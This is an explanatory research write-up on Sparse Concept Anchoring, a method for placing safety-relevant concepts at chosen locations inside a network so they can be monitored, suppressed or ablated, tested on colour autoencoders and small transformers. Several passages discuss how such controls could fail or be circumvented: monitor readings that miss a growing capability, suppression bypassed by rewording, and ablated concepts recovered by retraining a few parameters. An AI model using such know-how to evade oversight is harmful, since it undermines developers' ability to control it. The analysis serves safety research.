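# Placing Concepts at Known Locations in a Model's Representations for Monitoring and Control

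## Known locations for concepts and the three uses proposed for them

Concept anchoring is a way of training a neural network to represent a chosen concept, such as deception, at a place inside the network that developers picked beforehand. In ordinary training, developers choose a goal, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until the network does well at that goal. Developers don't choose where or in what form the network represents a particular idea, so researchers who want to know have to search for it after training.

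In 2025, Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, proposed choosing where a model will represent a few safety-relevant concepts before training it, instead of looking for them afterward. Fraser and Patryk Wielopolski developed the idea into a method named Sparse Concept Anchoring. The method is one form of predictable placement, a term for any training method that fixes in advance where a concept will be located, whether in the values a network computes or in its weights.

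### Reading and removing a concept

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. A list of two numbers corresponds to a point on a sheet of paper, or to an arrow from the centre to that point. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same. A layer's latent space is the space of all its possible activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a running internal state called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it, so later layers can use that result.

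Much research on these states assumes that concepts correspond to directions in latent space. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of directions, including one that was active on both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge.

A small example shows what one can do with such a direction. Suppose that harmfulness has the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1, and that some input produces the activation h = (2, 1). To read the concept, multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations, does little more than this in its simplest form. To remove the concept, subtract that amount of v from h:

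h′ = h − (h · v)v = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The reading along v is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, call this operation suppression. It is one kind of steering, which means changing activations while a model runs in order to change its output. Leaving out the subtraction undoes it. Weight ablation, by contrast, permanently sets to zero the weights that write to and read from the chosen dimensions. If v were (1, 0), the concept would occupy the first number of each activation, and ablation would zero the weights attached to that one number. This is why Fraser and Wielopolski place their concept on an axis.

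In the same example, a harmless concept has the direction u = (1, 0). An input that contains only this concept produces the activation (1, 0), on which the harmfulness probe gives a false reading of 0.6. Suppressing v changes the activation to (0.64, −0.48), so the harmless concept's reading drops from 1 to 0.64. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the general rule that removing one direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, where ρ measures the overlap between them (here 0.6). Nothing is lost when the directions are at right angles, and removing one removes both when they are exactly opposite. This overlap is called entanglement.

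A skewed version of the subtraction can delete v and leave u untouched, but Samanta and colleagues prove that such a map must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 in the example and about 7 at an overlap of 0.99. Building such a map also requires knowing where u is, and more generally where every concept worth protecting is.

Overlap is hard to avoid because a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research, work through the case of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the readings for the other two are negative, and replacing negative values with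 zero recovers the right answer exactly. When all three are equally present, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is present. The arrangement therefore works well for concepts that seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks and cautioned that it was unclear what carries over to real networks.

### The completeness problem

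Fraser opens *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* by asking how anyone would know that a search had found all of a model's directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, even if suppressing the ones it found made references to the bridge fade. A concept can be entangled with its neighbours, and it can also be fragmented into several representations that serve different contexts. Intervening on one fragment leaves the others working. In *SCA2*, the code repository for the project's current phase, Fraser (writing as z0u) calls this a completeness problem that no method applied after training can rule out.

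There is good evidence that searches miss some of a model's concepts. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request, yet a dictionary with room for 34 million entries had directions for only about 60% of them. A model can represent a place without a direction of its own by combining broader directions, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. The dictionary's size also affects what counts as one concept. A single San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary became two entries in the next and eleven in the largest.

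A second kind of miss is harder to notice. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Chanin and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in which a dictionary entry seemed to detect words beginning with S. It agreed fairly well with a separately trained probe but did not activate on the word "short". A different entry, specific to that word, carried the information about its first letter. Switching off this second entry lowered the correct letter's score relative to the other letters by more than 6 points, while switching off any other entry changed it by less than half a point. Inspecting only the first entry's strongest examples would not have revealed the problem. The intervention covers one entry in one dictionary, so it shows that this failure happens but not how common it is.

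Researchers can also look in the wrong part of the network. According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), methods for erasing knowledge from language models had concentrated on one type of layer and overlooked the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. When existing methods were extended to edit the embeddings too, models regained up to 33% less accuracy through further training. The amount of further training needed to restore a removed capability is called its relearning cost, and a low relearning cost suggests that the removal was incomplete.

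Failing to detect a concept is also weak evidence that it is absent. Shi and colleagues calculate that if two rarely active concepts point in opposite directions along one line, the best linear probe accounts for only half the variation in each, while a simple nonlinear readout is nearly perfect. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to stop reporting a feature until detection from the output was at chance (0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Restoring a single saved number, the output's bias, brought detection back to 0.815. *LEACE* (2023) points out that, in the worst case, a network could hold information in an effectively encrypted form that no practical decoder would recover, though real networks may not do this.

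Fraser is right that searching cannot prove that every copy of a concept has been found, but it is less clear that anchoring can. Anchoring pulls labelled examples of a concept toward a chosen place, and Fraser describes the training signal as a hint about where the concept should go if the network represents it at all. This signal does not rule out a second copy elsewhere. Additional terms can keep other material out of the reserved place, but they do not guarantee that the concept stays inside it. Only experiments can show whether anchored networks avoid second copies, and those experiments will rely on the same imperfect probes and relearning tests.

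### Fraser's proposal and its motives

Fraser presented the first results in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a 2025 post about tiny networks that reconstruct colours, with red standing in for a dangerous concept. The method adds terms to the training loss, the error score that training drives down. These terms anchor a concept by pulling a few labelled examples toward a chosen location, and they leave most other concepts free to arrange themselves. Fraser's project page, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, lists two expected benefits. Because the location is chosen in advance, developers would know the relevant directions before training starts and, if anchoring works, could take measurements at any point. Fraser also predicts that the anchors will attract similar concepts, which would make unrelated, benign ones less likely to become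 entangled with them.

Three motives stand behind the proposal, and they have unequal support.

One argument for anchoring concepts early is that early training fixes structure that is hard to change later. Fraser cites experiments by Achille, Rovere and Soatto on critical learning periods, in which networks lost plasticity early in training. These experiments support acting early in general, but they don't show that an early anchor on an abstract concept will hold through the rest of training, or that a late one would fail.

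Another motive is that bad behaviours appear to cluster. Fraser points to work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further) solely to write insecure code. The models then expressed anti-human views and gave malicious advice in unrelated conversations. This is called emergent misalignment, and *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* likewise describes small, specialised fine-tunes that induce harmful behaviour far outside their domain. The behaviour is well attested, but its cause is less certain. Fraser conjectures that these behaviours sit close together in latent space, perhaps because this compresses knowledge efficiently. The same outputs could appear if fine-tuning slightly changed many separate representations at once. This motive is also in some tension with the first, since a small amount of late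 training evidently changed a great deal. The two fit together if fine-tuning moves a model along directions that early training laid down, but that too is a guess.

The last motive is that only a few concepts matter for safety, so a developer could anchor those and leave the rest alone. Fraser and Wielopolski state this conditionally, and cite the millions of directions found in Claude 3 Sonnet, of which a small subset relate to safety. However, that dictionary is a weak basis for a count because it lacks features for about two in five London boroughs. The count also depends on how finely one divides the concepts. "Deception" may look like one concept but split into many features, as "San Francisco" split into eleven. The premise is plausible for now, but unproven.

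### Three claims that could be false

The 2025 post suggests that predictable representations "might" give developers better tools to monitor capabilities during training, to intervene on specific behaviours without a broad loss of performance, and to control models in a more fundamental way than constraints in the prompt do. Experiments could refute each of these claims if it were stated without the "might".

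The first proposed use is monitoring. A fixed location would let a researcher measure a concept in the same place throughout training. With a direction found by searching a trained network, a researcher who compares the network early and late in training must either repeat the search or assume that the direction has not moved. But an extra term in the training loss pulls labelled examples toward the fixed location, so a strong reading on similar examples may show only that this term worked. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a concept on six levels, and a claim that the concept can be read from the activations ranks near the bottom, well below a claim that it plays a part in what the model does. The monitoring claim fails if a capability grows while the reading stays flat, or if the reading rises and no capability follows.

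The claim about intervention is that it can be selective, removing the target concept while leaving everything else intact. The 1 − ρ² rule gives reason for optimism. If training holds other concepts at right angles to the anchored one, suppressing it leaves them unchanged, and developers can work this out before they intervene. Fraser regards such advance bounds on side-effects as the method's distinguishing advantage. However, the rule describes activations at one layer, and Samanta and colleagues state explicitly that it does not predict errors in the output, which depend on everything the later layers do. Damage to neighbouring abilities would refute the claim, and so would a second copy of the target that survives the intervention.

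Developers often control a language model with written instructions in its prompt, which compete with whatever the user writes. A subtraction inside the network applies to every prompt, but Fraser lists as an open question whether information in a transformer could bypass it through the residual stream or through attention, the mechanism by which one token's state draws on those of other tokens. If rewording a request brings the behaviour back, control still depends on the prompt. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without the subtraction. Ablation remains in any copy of the weights, but its protection depends on how hard the concept is to relearn.

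### Harmfulness, deception and security knowledge

Fraser names harmfulness, deception and security-relevant knowledge as example targets. These are different kinds of things, and a placement that suits one may not suit the others.

Harmfulness is the concept most like a topic. Readers can often tell from a passage alone whether it is harmful, so labelled examples are fairly easy to collect, although Fraser concedes that the labels are subjective. The difficulty is in removing the concept, because a model that can no longer represent harm may also be unable to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Fraser plans to test a toy version of this problem by checking whether suppression can stop a small model from completing a colour-mixing equation while leaving it able to judge whether a finished equation is true.

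Deception depends on intent, so a labeller can't tell from the words alone whether a false sentence is a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a play. Templeton and colleagues, who found directions related to lying, warn against reading too much into them, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. An anchor trained on passages that contain lies could mark lying as a topic. It would then be active when a model summarises *Othello* and might stay inactive when the model misleads its user.

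Security knowledge is a large collection of facts and skills. A single direction might indicate that a conversation concerns software vulnerabilities, and suppressing it might make the model worse at discussing them, but the facts could remain in the weights and embeddings, where a little retraining could restore them. For this kind of target, reserving a set of parameters may make more sense than reserving a direction. Even with perfect placement, removing the knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders, because patching a flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

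## Anchoring a colour in a small autoencoder

Fraser and Wielopolski tested anchoring on a concept with none of these difficulties, the colour red. A screen colour consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, for its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so anyone can calculate how close a colour is to red. Their network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal layer. An encoder turns the three numbers into an activation of four or five numbers, and a decoder turns that activation back into a colour. The decoder gets no other information about the input, so no information can bypass an intervention at this layer, whereas in a transformer it might. Their paper first appeared in December 2025 and then, in 2026, in the proceedings of a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

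### The terms of the loss

The training loss is a weighted sum:

loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × anchor + further anchoring terms

The reconstruction error measures how well the network reproduces the input colour. It is the squared difference between the input and output colours, averaged over the three channels. The other terms act on the activation, and each has its own weight λ.

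The network divides each activation z by its length, giving ẑ = z / ‖z‖, and passes ẑ to the decoder. Every colour becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. For two points, the dot product ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. This normalisation is part of the architecture, so it applies throughout training.

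The separation term keeps colours from bunching up on the sphere. For every pair of colours in a training batch, it raises the cosine to the 100th power, and then it averages over the pairs:

separation = average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs i ≠ j

The term pushes near-duplicates apart and has almost no effect on other pairs, because a pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003. Since its power is even, the term as printed would also penalise pairs at exactly opposite points. The code in *Experiment 2.4.1*, the project's notebook for the simpler of the paper's two designs, calls the term with an option named "shift", which presumably corrects this.

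Four further terms concern particular concepts. The table gives each term's value for an activation at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), with red's anchor v at (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Term | Formula | Samples it acts on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ · v | Samples labelled red | 0.4 |
| Subspace (axes 1 and 2) | Sum of ẑᵢ² over all other axes | Samples with the concept's label | 0 |
| Anti-anchor (at −v) | max(0, −ẑ · v) | All | 0 |
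| Anti-subspace (axis 1) | Sum of ẑᵢ² over the reserved axis | All | 0.36 |

The anchor term falls to zero when a labelled sample aligns exactly with v. The subspace term suits concepts that need more than one direction, such as hue, which is circular. Fraser and Wielopolski used this term in some models to draw vivid colours to the first two axes, where they formed a colour wheel. The two repelling terms need no labels because they push every sample away, including the red ones.

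### Labels and schedules

On average, about 83 of the 96,064 training samples carried the label "red", or 0.09%. The training set was a grid of only 512 colours, and the network met each of them about 188 times. Whenever a colour came up, it got the label with probability

p = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red therefore got the label 8% of the time, orange 0.8% of the time and blue never. The same colour could have the label in one batch and lack it in the next.

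Fraser and Wielopolski designed this labelling scheme to simulate the patchy labels one might get for web text, and they conclude that the method tolerates noise. The labels are sparse, but the noise is mild. Most errors are omissions, and when a colour other than pure red gets the label, it is usually close to pure red. An automated labeller for deception would make worse mistakes, such as marking a scene from a novel as a lie, and the colour experiments don't show how many of those mistakes anchoring can tolerate.

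Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights λ that worked for any of the experiments, so they changed the weights over the 1,500 steps of training. They tuned these schedules by hand while watching how the latent space developed. In the simpler design, the anchoring terms were strongest in the middle of training and then weakened so that the network could improve its reconstructions.

In the design that reserves an axis for red, the formulas suggest why fixed weights fail. Take pure red, and let c be its alignment with the red axis. The anchor pulls on it in 8% of its appearances and the anti-subspace term pushes on it in all of them. Leaving the other terms aside, the average cost is

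0.08 × λ_anchor × (1 − c) + λ_clear × c²

This is lowest at c = 0.04 × λ_anchor / λ_clear. Red can reach its anchor, at c = 1, only if the clearing weight is at most one twenty-fifth of the anchor weight, and a weight that small may be too weak to clear the axis. A schedule avoids this conflict by clearing first and anchoring later. In *Experiment 2.9.1*, the notebook for this design, the clearing weight starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.003 by step 750, and the anchor dominates from about step 200.

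In both notebooks, all of these weights reached zero at step 1,425, so nothing held red in place for the last 75 steps. Red was still at its anchor when training ended. This is weak evidence that an early anchor can persist, because training continued for only 75 steps and on the same 512 colours.

Tuning by hand was easy because each training run took only a minute or two, but it would take far longer with a language model. The tuning is also the closest these experiments come to monitoring. Knowing the axes in advance made the latent space easy to plot and watch, but Fraser and Wielopolski did not test whether a reading along red's axis tracks the network's growing ability to reconstruct red.

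### Where the expected errors come from

Fraser and Wielopolski worked out in advance how badly the network should reconstruct red after each intervention.

Suppose that red sits exactly at (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppressing it leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder has nothing to go on except its biases, the constants it adds whatever the input is. If these biases produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the error is

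[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 1/4

Weight ablation acts one step earlier, before the network divides the activation by its length. Zeroing the weights of the first axis leaves red with only small values on the other axes. The division scales these back up to length 1, which puts red back on the sphere in an arbitrary direction. If the decoder turns that direction into a uniformly random colour (r, g, b), then (1 − r)², g² and b² each average 1/3, and so does the error.

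In the selected models, red had an error of 0.284 after suppression and 0.343 after ablation. These errors are above 1/4 and 1/3, the values expected under assumptions about the decoder. Fraser and Wielopolski describe such results as approaching theoretical bounds, but the expected values are not bounds. The error could in principle be as low as 0, if the decoder returned red unchanged, or as high as 1, if it turned red into cyan.

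The value of 1/4 depends on which grey the biases produce. A darker grey of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would give 2/9, or 0.222, the lowest error any neutral grey can have. In the model with a reserved axis, suppressed red had an error of 0.213, so the output must have kept a slight red tint.

The match with 1/3 is even weaker evidence, because 1/3 is the average error over many random colours. The error for a single random colour would typically differ from it by about 0.17, so the assumption doesn't explain why one colour in one model came as close as 0.343. In the simpler design, the error for ablated red is 0.3333333 to seven decimal places, which a random colour would be very unlikely to give. Black, yellow and magenta each differ from red in exactly one channel and therefore give exactly 1/3, so the decoder was almost certainly producing one of those.

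Still, an error of about 0.3 is large whatever its explanation, and the interventions did stop these networks from reproducing red.

### Why ablation damaged cyan

The simpler design, which Fraser and Wielopolski call anchored, uses only attraction. It has four latent dimensions and one hidden layer of 16 units on each side. The other, which they call isolated, adds the two repelling terms and has five latent dimensions and two hidden layers of 10 units. The table shows how much each intervention increased the reconstruction error, according to the two notebooks.

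| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
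| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Light grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the anchored design, ablation destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red and badly damaged its neighbours. The anchor fixed red at one end of an axis but did not constrain the other end, where the network placed cyan, red's complementary colour. Zeroing the axis therefore removed both colours. Models trained without the subspace term also lost cyan, with an increase of 0.25, so the colour wheel was not the cause.

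The reason suppression spared cyan is less obvious. In the main text, Fraser and Wielopolski define suppression as ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v, the same subtraction as in the earlier example with harmfulness. If cyan is at (−1, 0, 0, 0), this formula subtracts −1 times v and leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), as it does for red. The decoder would then produce the same output for both colours, and cyan could not have kept its near-perfect reconstruction.

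The formula in the appendix is different:

ẑ′ = ẑ − h(α)(ẑ · v)v, where α = max(0, ẑ · v)

Here α is the alignment with red, with negative values counted as zero, and h sets the strength of the suppression. The appendix equates the main-text version with h(α) = α, but that would remove only half of the red component from an activation whose alignment is 0.5. The code in *Experiment 2.4.1* actually applies full strength to every activation within 90 degrees of red and leaves the rest unchanged. The results are consistent with this, as seven colours from lime round to purple show no change to nine decimal places.

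So the suppression that worked acts on only one side of the axis, which makes it more selective than a plain projection. Ablation can't reproduce this one-sided effect, because a weight multiplies positive and negative values alike.

### Clearing the axis

The project's first attempt to delete only red failed. In *Experiment 2.8*, an anti-anchor in a four-dimensional network kept colours away from the point opposite red, but many pinks, greys and greens moved to red's side of the axis instead. Zeroing the axis then raised the median error from about 0.00001 to 0.044. Most greys came out much too bright. Of the vivid colours, only greens and blues remained, and they were washed out.

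*Experiment 2.9* attributes the failure to too many constraints for such a small network, and counting dimensions makes this more precise. The activations lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. With four latent dimensions, the surface has three, which is as many as colours need. Removing red's axis leaves a surface with only two, so the other colours can't move off that axis without losing information. With five latent dimensions, the surface still has three after one axis is removed.

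The next version therefore added a fifth dimension, a second hidden layer and a term that kept greyish colours off red's axis. Ablation now mostly damaged colours near red, although it damaged red-orange more than pure red. The final isolated design replaced the term for greyish colours with the anti-subspace term, which, unlike the earlier term, needs no labels. In the selected model, ablating red left cyan intact. Among colours unrelated to red, light grey was damaged most, with an error of 0.0025, which amounts to about 5% of each channel's range.

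Fraser and Wielopolski say the repelling terms made selective ablation possible. This is plausible, but their two designs also differ in latent dimensions, depth and layer width, and only one includes the colour-wheel term. Training the larger network with and without repulsion, and changing nothing else, would be a cleaner test. Selective ablation also relied on a spare dimension, which was easy to provide for three-dimensional data but may be harder to find in a language model.

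Another of their experiments suggests that some concepts don't need other concepts cleared from their axes. Fraser and Wielopolski drew vivid colours to the first two axes of a four-dimensional network, with no anchor for red and no repulsion, and then ablated both axes. Errors rose by between 0.16 and 0.33 for the vivid colours they tested, but did not measurably rise for black, grey and white. Hue is circular, so it occupies both ends of both axes and leaves no end free for another concept. The ablated network kept some information about brightness. It darkened red, green and blue and brightened yellow, cyan and magenta, as expected if each colour had moved to a nearby shade of grey.

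### Typical runs and selected runs

All the results in the table come from selected models. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks per design from different random starting weights. They kept the runs that no other run beat on all three criteria (reconstruction, placement of the concepts and selectivity), then chose the most selective of these.

They measure selectivity with R², the share of the variation in error across colours that is explained by each colour's similarity to red, raised to a power. A score of 1 would mean that this quantity predicts the error perfectly.

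| | Selected model | Mean ± standard deviation | Range over 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored design | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Ablation, isolated design | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.98 |

Suppression worked in every run, and the selected model is only slightly better than a typical one. The choice of model matters much more for ablation. The worst run scored 0.06, so the damage had almost nothing to do with redness, even though all 60 networks reportedly had the intended geometry. Putting a concept in the right place therefore did not guarantee that deleting it would be selective. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute this to the renormalisation, which they say redistributes what is left unreliably, and suggest replacing the removed component with a constant chosen to do the least harm.

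Training 60 networks on colours and keeping the best takes little compute. A company that trains a large language model can't do this, so the spread of results across the 60 runs is a better guide to what it could expect than the best result.

R² has two other limitations that matter for safety. It measures the pattern of the damage but not the amount, so a weak suppression that barely affected red could score just as well if its effect faded in the right proportion. It also counts damage to similar colours as a success. Orange and pink lost about half as much as red under suppression, and the paper's main table of results includes neither. Fraser and Wielopolski take this gradation as a sign that the intervention follows the structure of the colours, which seems right for redness. But if red stood for exploiting a software flaw, orange might stand for patching it, and suppressing the first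 could also impair the second.

### Whether geometry can bound the side effects

Fraser claims that developers can calculate side effects in advance. The colour experiments let readers check this because the paper lays out the reasoning step by step.

Suppression changes an activation by −(ẑ · v)v, and the length of this change is the activation's alignment with red. This follows from geometry and holds for any network. Fraser and Wielopolski then assume that the decoder is roughly linear, so that the output moves in proportion to the activation and the squared error grows with the square of the alignment. They also assume that alignment inside the network matches the similarity between colours. Together, these assumptions give the testable prediction that squared error should be proportional to the square of the similarity.

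The prediction fits well overall, with an R² of 0.99 in the selected model, but it is less accurate for individual colours. On the similarity measure used, orange has a similarity to red of 2/3 and yellow 1/3. If the increase in error scaled exactly with the square of similarity, red's increase of 0.284 would imply increases of 0.126 for orange and 0.032 for yellow. The measured increases were 0.154 and 0.046, which are 22% and 45% larger.

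There is little reason to expect a linear approximation to hold here, because it is reliable only for small changes. Suppressing red moves the activation by the full radius of the sphere, to the centre, where the decoder never received an input during training. A true upper bound would also require the decoder's greatest sensitivity, L, which is the most its output can move per unit of movement in the activation. The output could then move by at most L times the alignment. Fraser and Wielopolski do not report L, which can differ greatly between two networks with identical latent spaces. The measured fit supports their assumption, but they obtained it by intervening and looking at the outputs, which an advance bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

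The effect of ablation is harder to predict than that of suppression. If an activation has alignment c with red, zeroing the red axis and rescaling the remainder to length 1 moves the activation by a squared distance of 2 − 2√(1 − c²). For small c this is close to the c² for suppression, but at c = 0.9 it is 1.13 against 0.81, and it approaches 2 as c approaches 1. This may partly explain why Fraser and Wielopolski found that the error after ablation follows the cube of similarity and not the square. They proposed renormalisation as a hypothesis after seeing the cubic pattern in their results. The formula also doesn't determine where the activation ends up. For a colour close to red, that depends on the small values left on the other axes, which vary from run to run.

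If an activation is at right angles to the anchor, the intervention leaves it unchanged, so the decoder's output also stays the same, however nonlinear the decoder is. To rely on this guarantee, a developer would have to measure every activation worth protecting. If an activation partly overlaps with the anchor, how much the intervention damages the output still depends on the rest of the network.

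### What ablation leaves behind

Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that ablation may leave traces that help someone recover the concept, and that the tidy geometry of an anchored network might make recovery easier. After ablation, a red input produces an unusually short activation before the network scales it to length 1. Anyone with the weights could run many inputs through the encoder and look for short activations to find out what the developer removed.

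Fraser and Wielopolski also tried pruning, which removes the zeroed dimension from the network. In *Experiment 2.9.1*, pruning gives exactly the same errors as ablation. It hides the gap left by the zeroed weights, but they expect the removed concept to have left an imprint on the remaining dimensions that someone might still detect.

Ablation also sets only 21 parameters to zero in the isolated design. These are the ten weights and one bias that write to red's axis, and the ten weights that read from it. The rest of the encoder and decoder, which learned to process red along with the other colours, is unchanged. Someone might be able to restore red by retraining only those 21 parameters on a few red samples. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether such attacks are practical, and they report no attempt to retrain an ablated network, so we don't know how much retraining it would take to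 restore red.

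## Anchoring a colour in a small transformer

The colour autoencoder had only one activation where red could be placed, whereas a transformer has a state for every token at every layer. *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* (Fraser, 2026) reports a series of experiments on whether anchoring still works in a transformer.

### The task and the network

Fraser trained small transformers to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". The vocabulary had 216 colours, made from six levels each of red, green and blue. Each colour was a single token. The trained models answered almost perfectly even on pairs of colours left out of training.

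The tokens are arbitrary symbols and the models never received any colour values, but the models still learned how the colours relate. Fraser fitted a linear probe to the token embeddings of 215 colours, used it to predict the red, green and blue values of the one left out, and repeated this for every colour. The predictions roughly reproduced the RGB cube.

The network has four layers and states of 64 numbers. It is a simplified version of the architecture that Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, introduced. Instead of simply adding the output of each block (attention, or the part of a layer that processes each token separately) to the token's state, nGPT moves the state part of the way toward that output and then rescales it to length 1:

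h ← Norm(h + α(h_block − h))

Here α holds learned step sizes. Every state therefore lies on a sphere, as in the autoencoder, and its alignment with an anchor at (1, 0, 0, …) is its first number. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, used this design in much larger language models, with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest needed about half as much training text as an unnormalised equivalent to reach the same loss.

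A random direction in 64 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√64 = 0.125 with any given axis, compared with 0.5 in four dimensions. In models without an anchor, Fraser found that the colours were nearly perpendicular to every axis, and so expected that anchoring a colour to one axis would cause little disruption. This is reasonable for a network with 64 dimensions and a three-dimensional set of colours to represent. A language model has far more dimensions, but also far more concepts to fit into them.

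### Labels that cover a whole equation

Fraser labelled entire equations, to imitate labels such as "this paragraph is about protein synthesis". In the first experiments, the label depended on the first colour in the equation. As in the autoencoder, equations received the label 8% of the time if that colour was pure red and less often if it was similar to red, so about 0.12% of training equations had a label. Pure red was the first colour in only 31% of the labelled equations, and one of the ten reddest colours was first in 85%.

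Such a label doesn't specify which state training should move. An equation of five tokens has 25 states, counting the embeddings and the output of each of the four layers, and only five of them belong to the token "red". In a paragraph of several hundred tokens, the relevant share could be much smaller. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The labels showed that a concept appeared in a chunk of text but not which tokens expressed it, and the developers added token-level annotations for part of the training.

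*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked 17 concepts in 29 models and found that a concept's direction usually rotates a good deal over the layers that build it up. In 15.4% of cases, the directions at the start and end of those layers were almost perpendicular. Fraser's anchor pulls toward the same direction at every layer, which makes the concept easier to read later but may work against how a larger model would process it.

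### What a uniform pull did

In their paper on autoencoders, Fraser and Wielopolski had suggested that applying a weak pull to all tokens in a labelled passage might be enough. The first transformer experiment did the equivalent by averaging the anchor term over all states, with no repulsion.

Red moved to the chosen axis, but the other colours moved toward it too. When the first colour was red, the states at the plus sign, the second colour and the equals sign also pointed toward the red anchor.

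The architecture suggests why. At the embedding stage, a token's state is the same in every equation. If "red + blue = purple" is labelled, a uniform pull therefore moves the embedding of "blue" toward red's anchor in every equation. Every colour sometimes appears second in a labelled equation, so every colour gets pulled. In later layers, attention lets a state depend on the tokens before it, so the state at the equals sign can point toward the anchor only when red came earlier. This harms the other colours less, but a monitor that reads the axis at the equals sign would detect that the equation contains red, not that the token itself means red.

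### Reserving the axis

In the second experiment, Fraser independently varied whether to include the anti-subspace term, which pushes every state off the reserved axis, and whether to apply the anchor to all positions or only to the first colour. Each change helped, restricting the anchor helped more, and combining the two worked somewhat better than either alone.

Repulsion restored the separation between colours because it acts on every line, while the anchor acts on about one line in 800. Blue rarely has a label, so the force on it is mostly repulsion. Restricting the anchor to the first colour solved the other half of the problem, but only because Fraser knew where the red token was. A developer with labels only for whole passages would not know where the relevant token was.

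Repulsion still needed a schedule. Keeping it high for longer stopped other colours from drifting toward the anchor, while red stayed more closely aligned with it. In a later survey of settings, Fraser replaced the schedule with constant repulsion that added up to the same total, and the alignment of intermediate colours no longer reflected how red they were. The anchor didn't need a schedule, and half the training was enough. The recipe is therefore simpler than the autoencoder's, though the repulsion schedule still has to be tuned.

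### Pooling with a soft minimum

To target the pull without knowing the position, Fraser replaced the plain average over an equation's tokens with mellowmax, a function that Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed for a different purpose. For n values x₁ to xₙ, it is

mm_ω(x) = (1/ω) × log[(1/n) × (e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ))]

As ω approaches zero, the result approaches the average. As ω becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. Here each x is a state's distance from the anchor, 1 − h · v, so a negative ω makes the loss depend mostly on the state that is already closest. The share of the pull that falls on state i is the function's derivative:

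e^(ωxᵢ) / (e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ))

Suppose the five states of "red + blue = purple" at one layer have the distances in the table. The values of ω are illustrative.

| Token | Distance from anchor | Share, plain average | Share, ω = −1 | Share, ω = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.2 | 20% | 34.5% | 90.5% |
| + | 1.0 | 20% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| blue | 1.0 | 20% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| = | 1.0 | 20% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
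| purple | 0.8 | 20% | 18.9% | 4.5% |

The loss falls from 0.80 with the plain average to 0.75 at ω = −1 and 0.50 at ω = −5. At ω = −5, training can reduce the loss by moving "red", and moving anything else would do little to reduce it.

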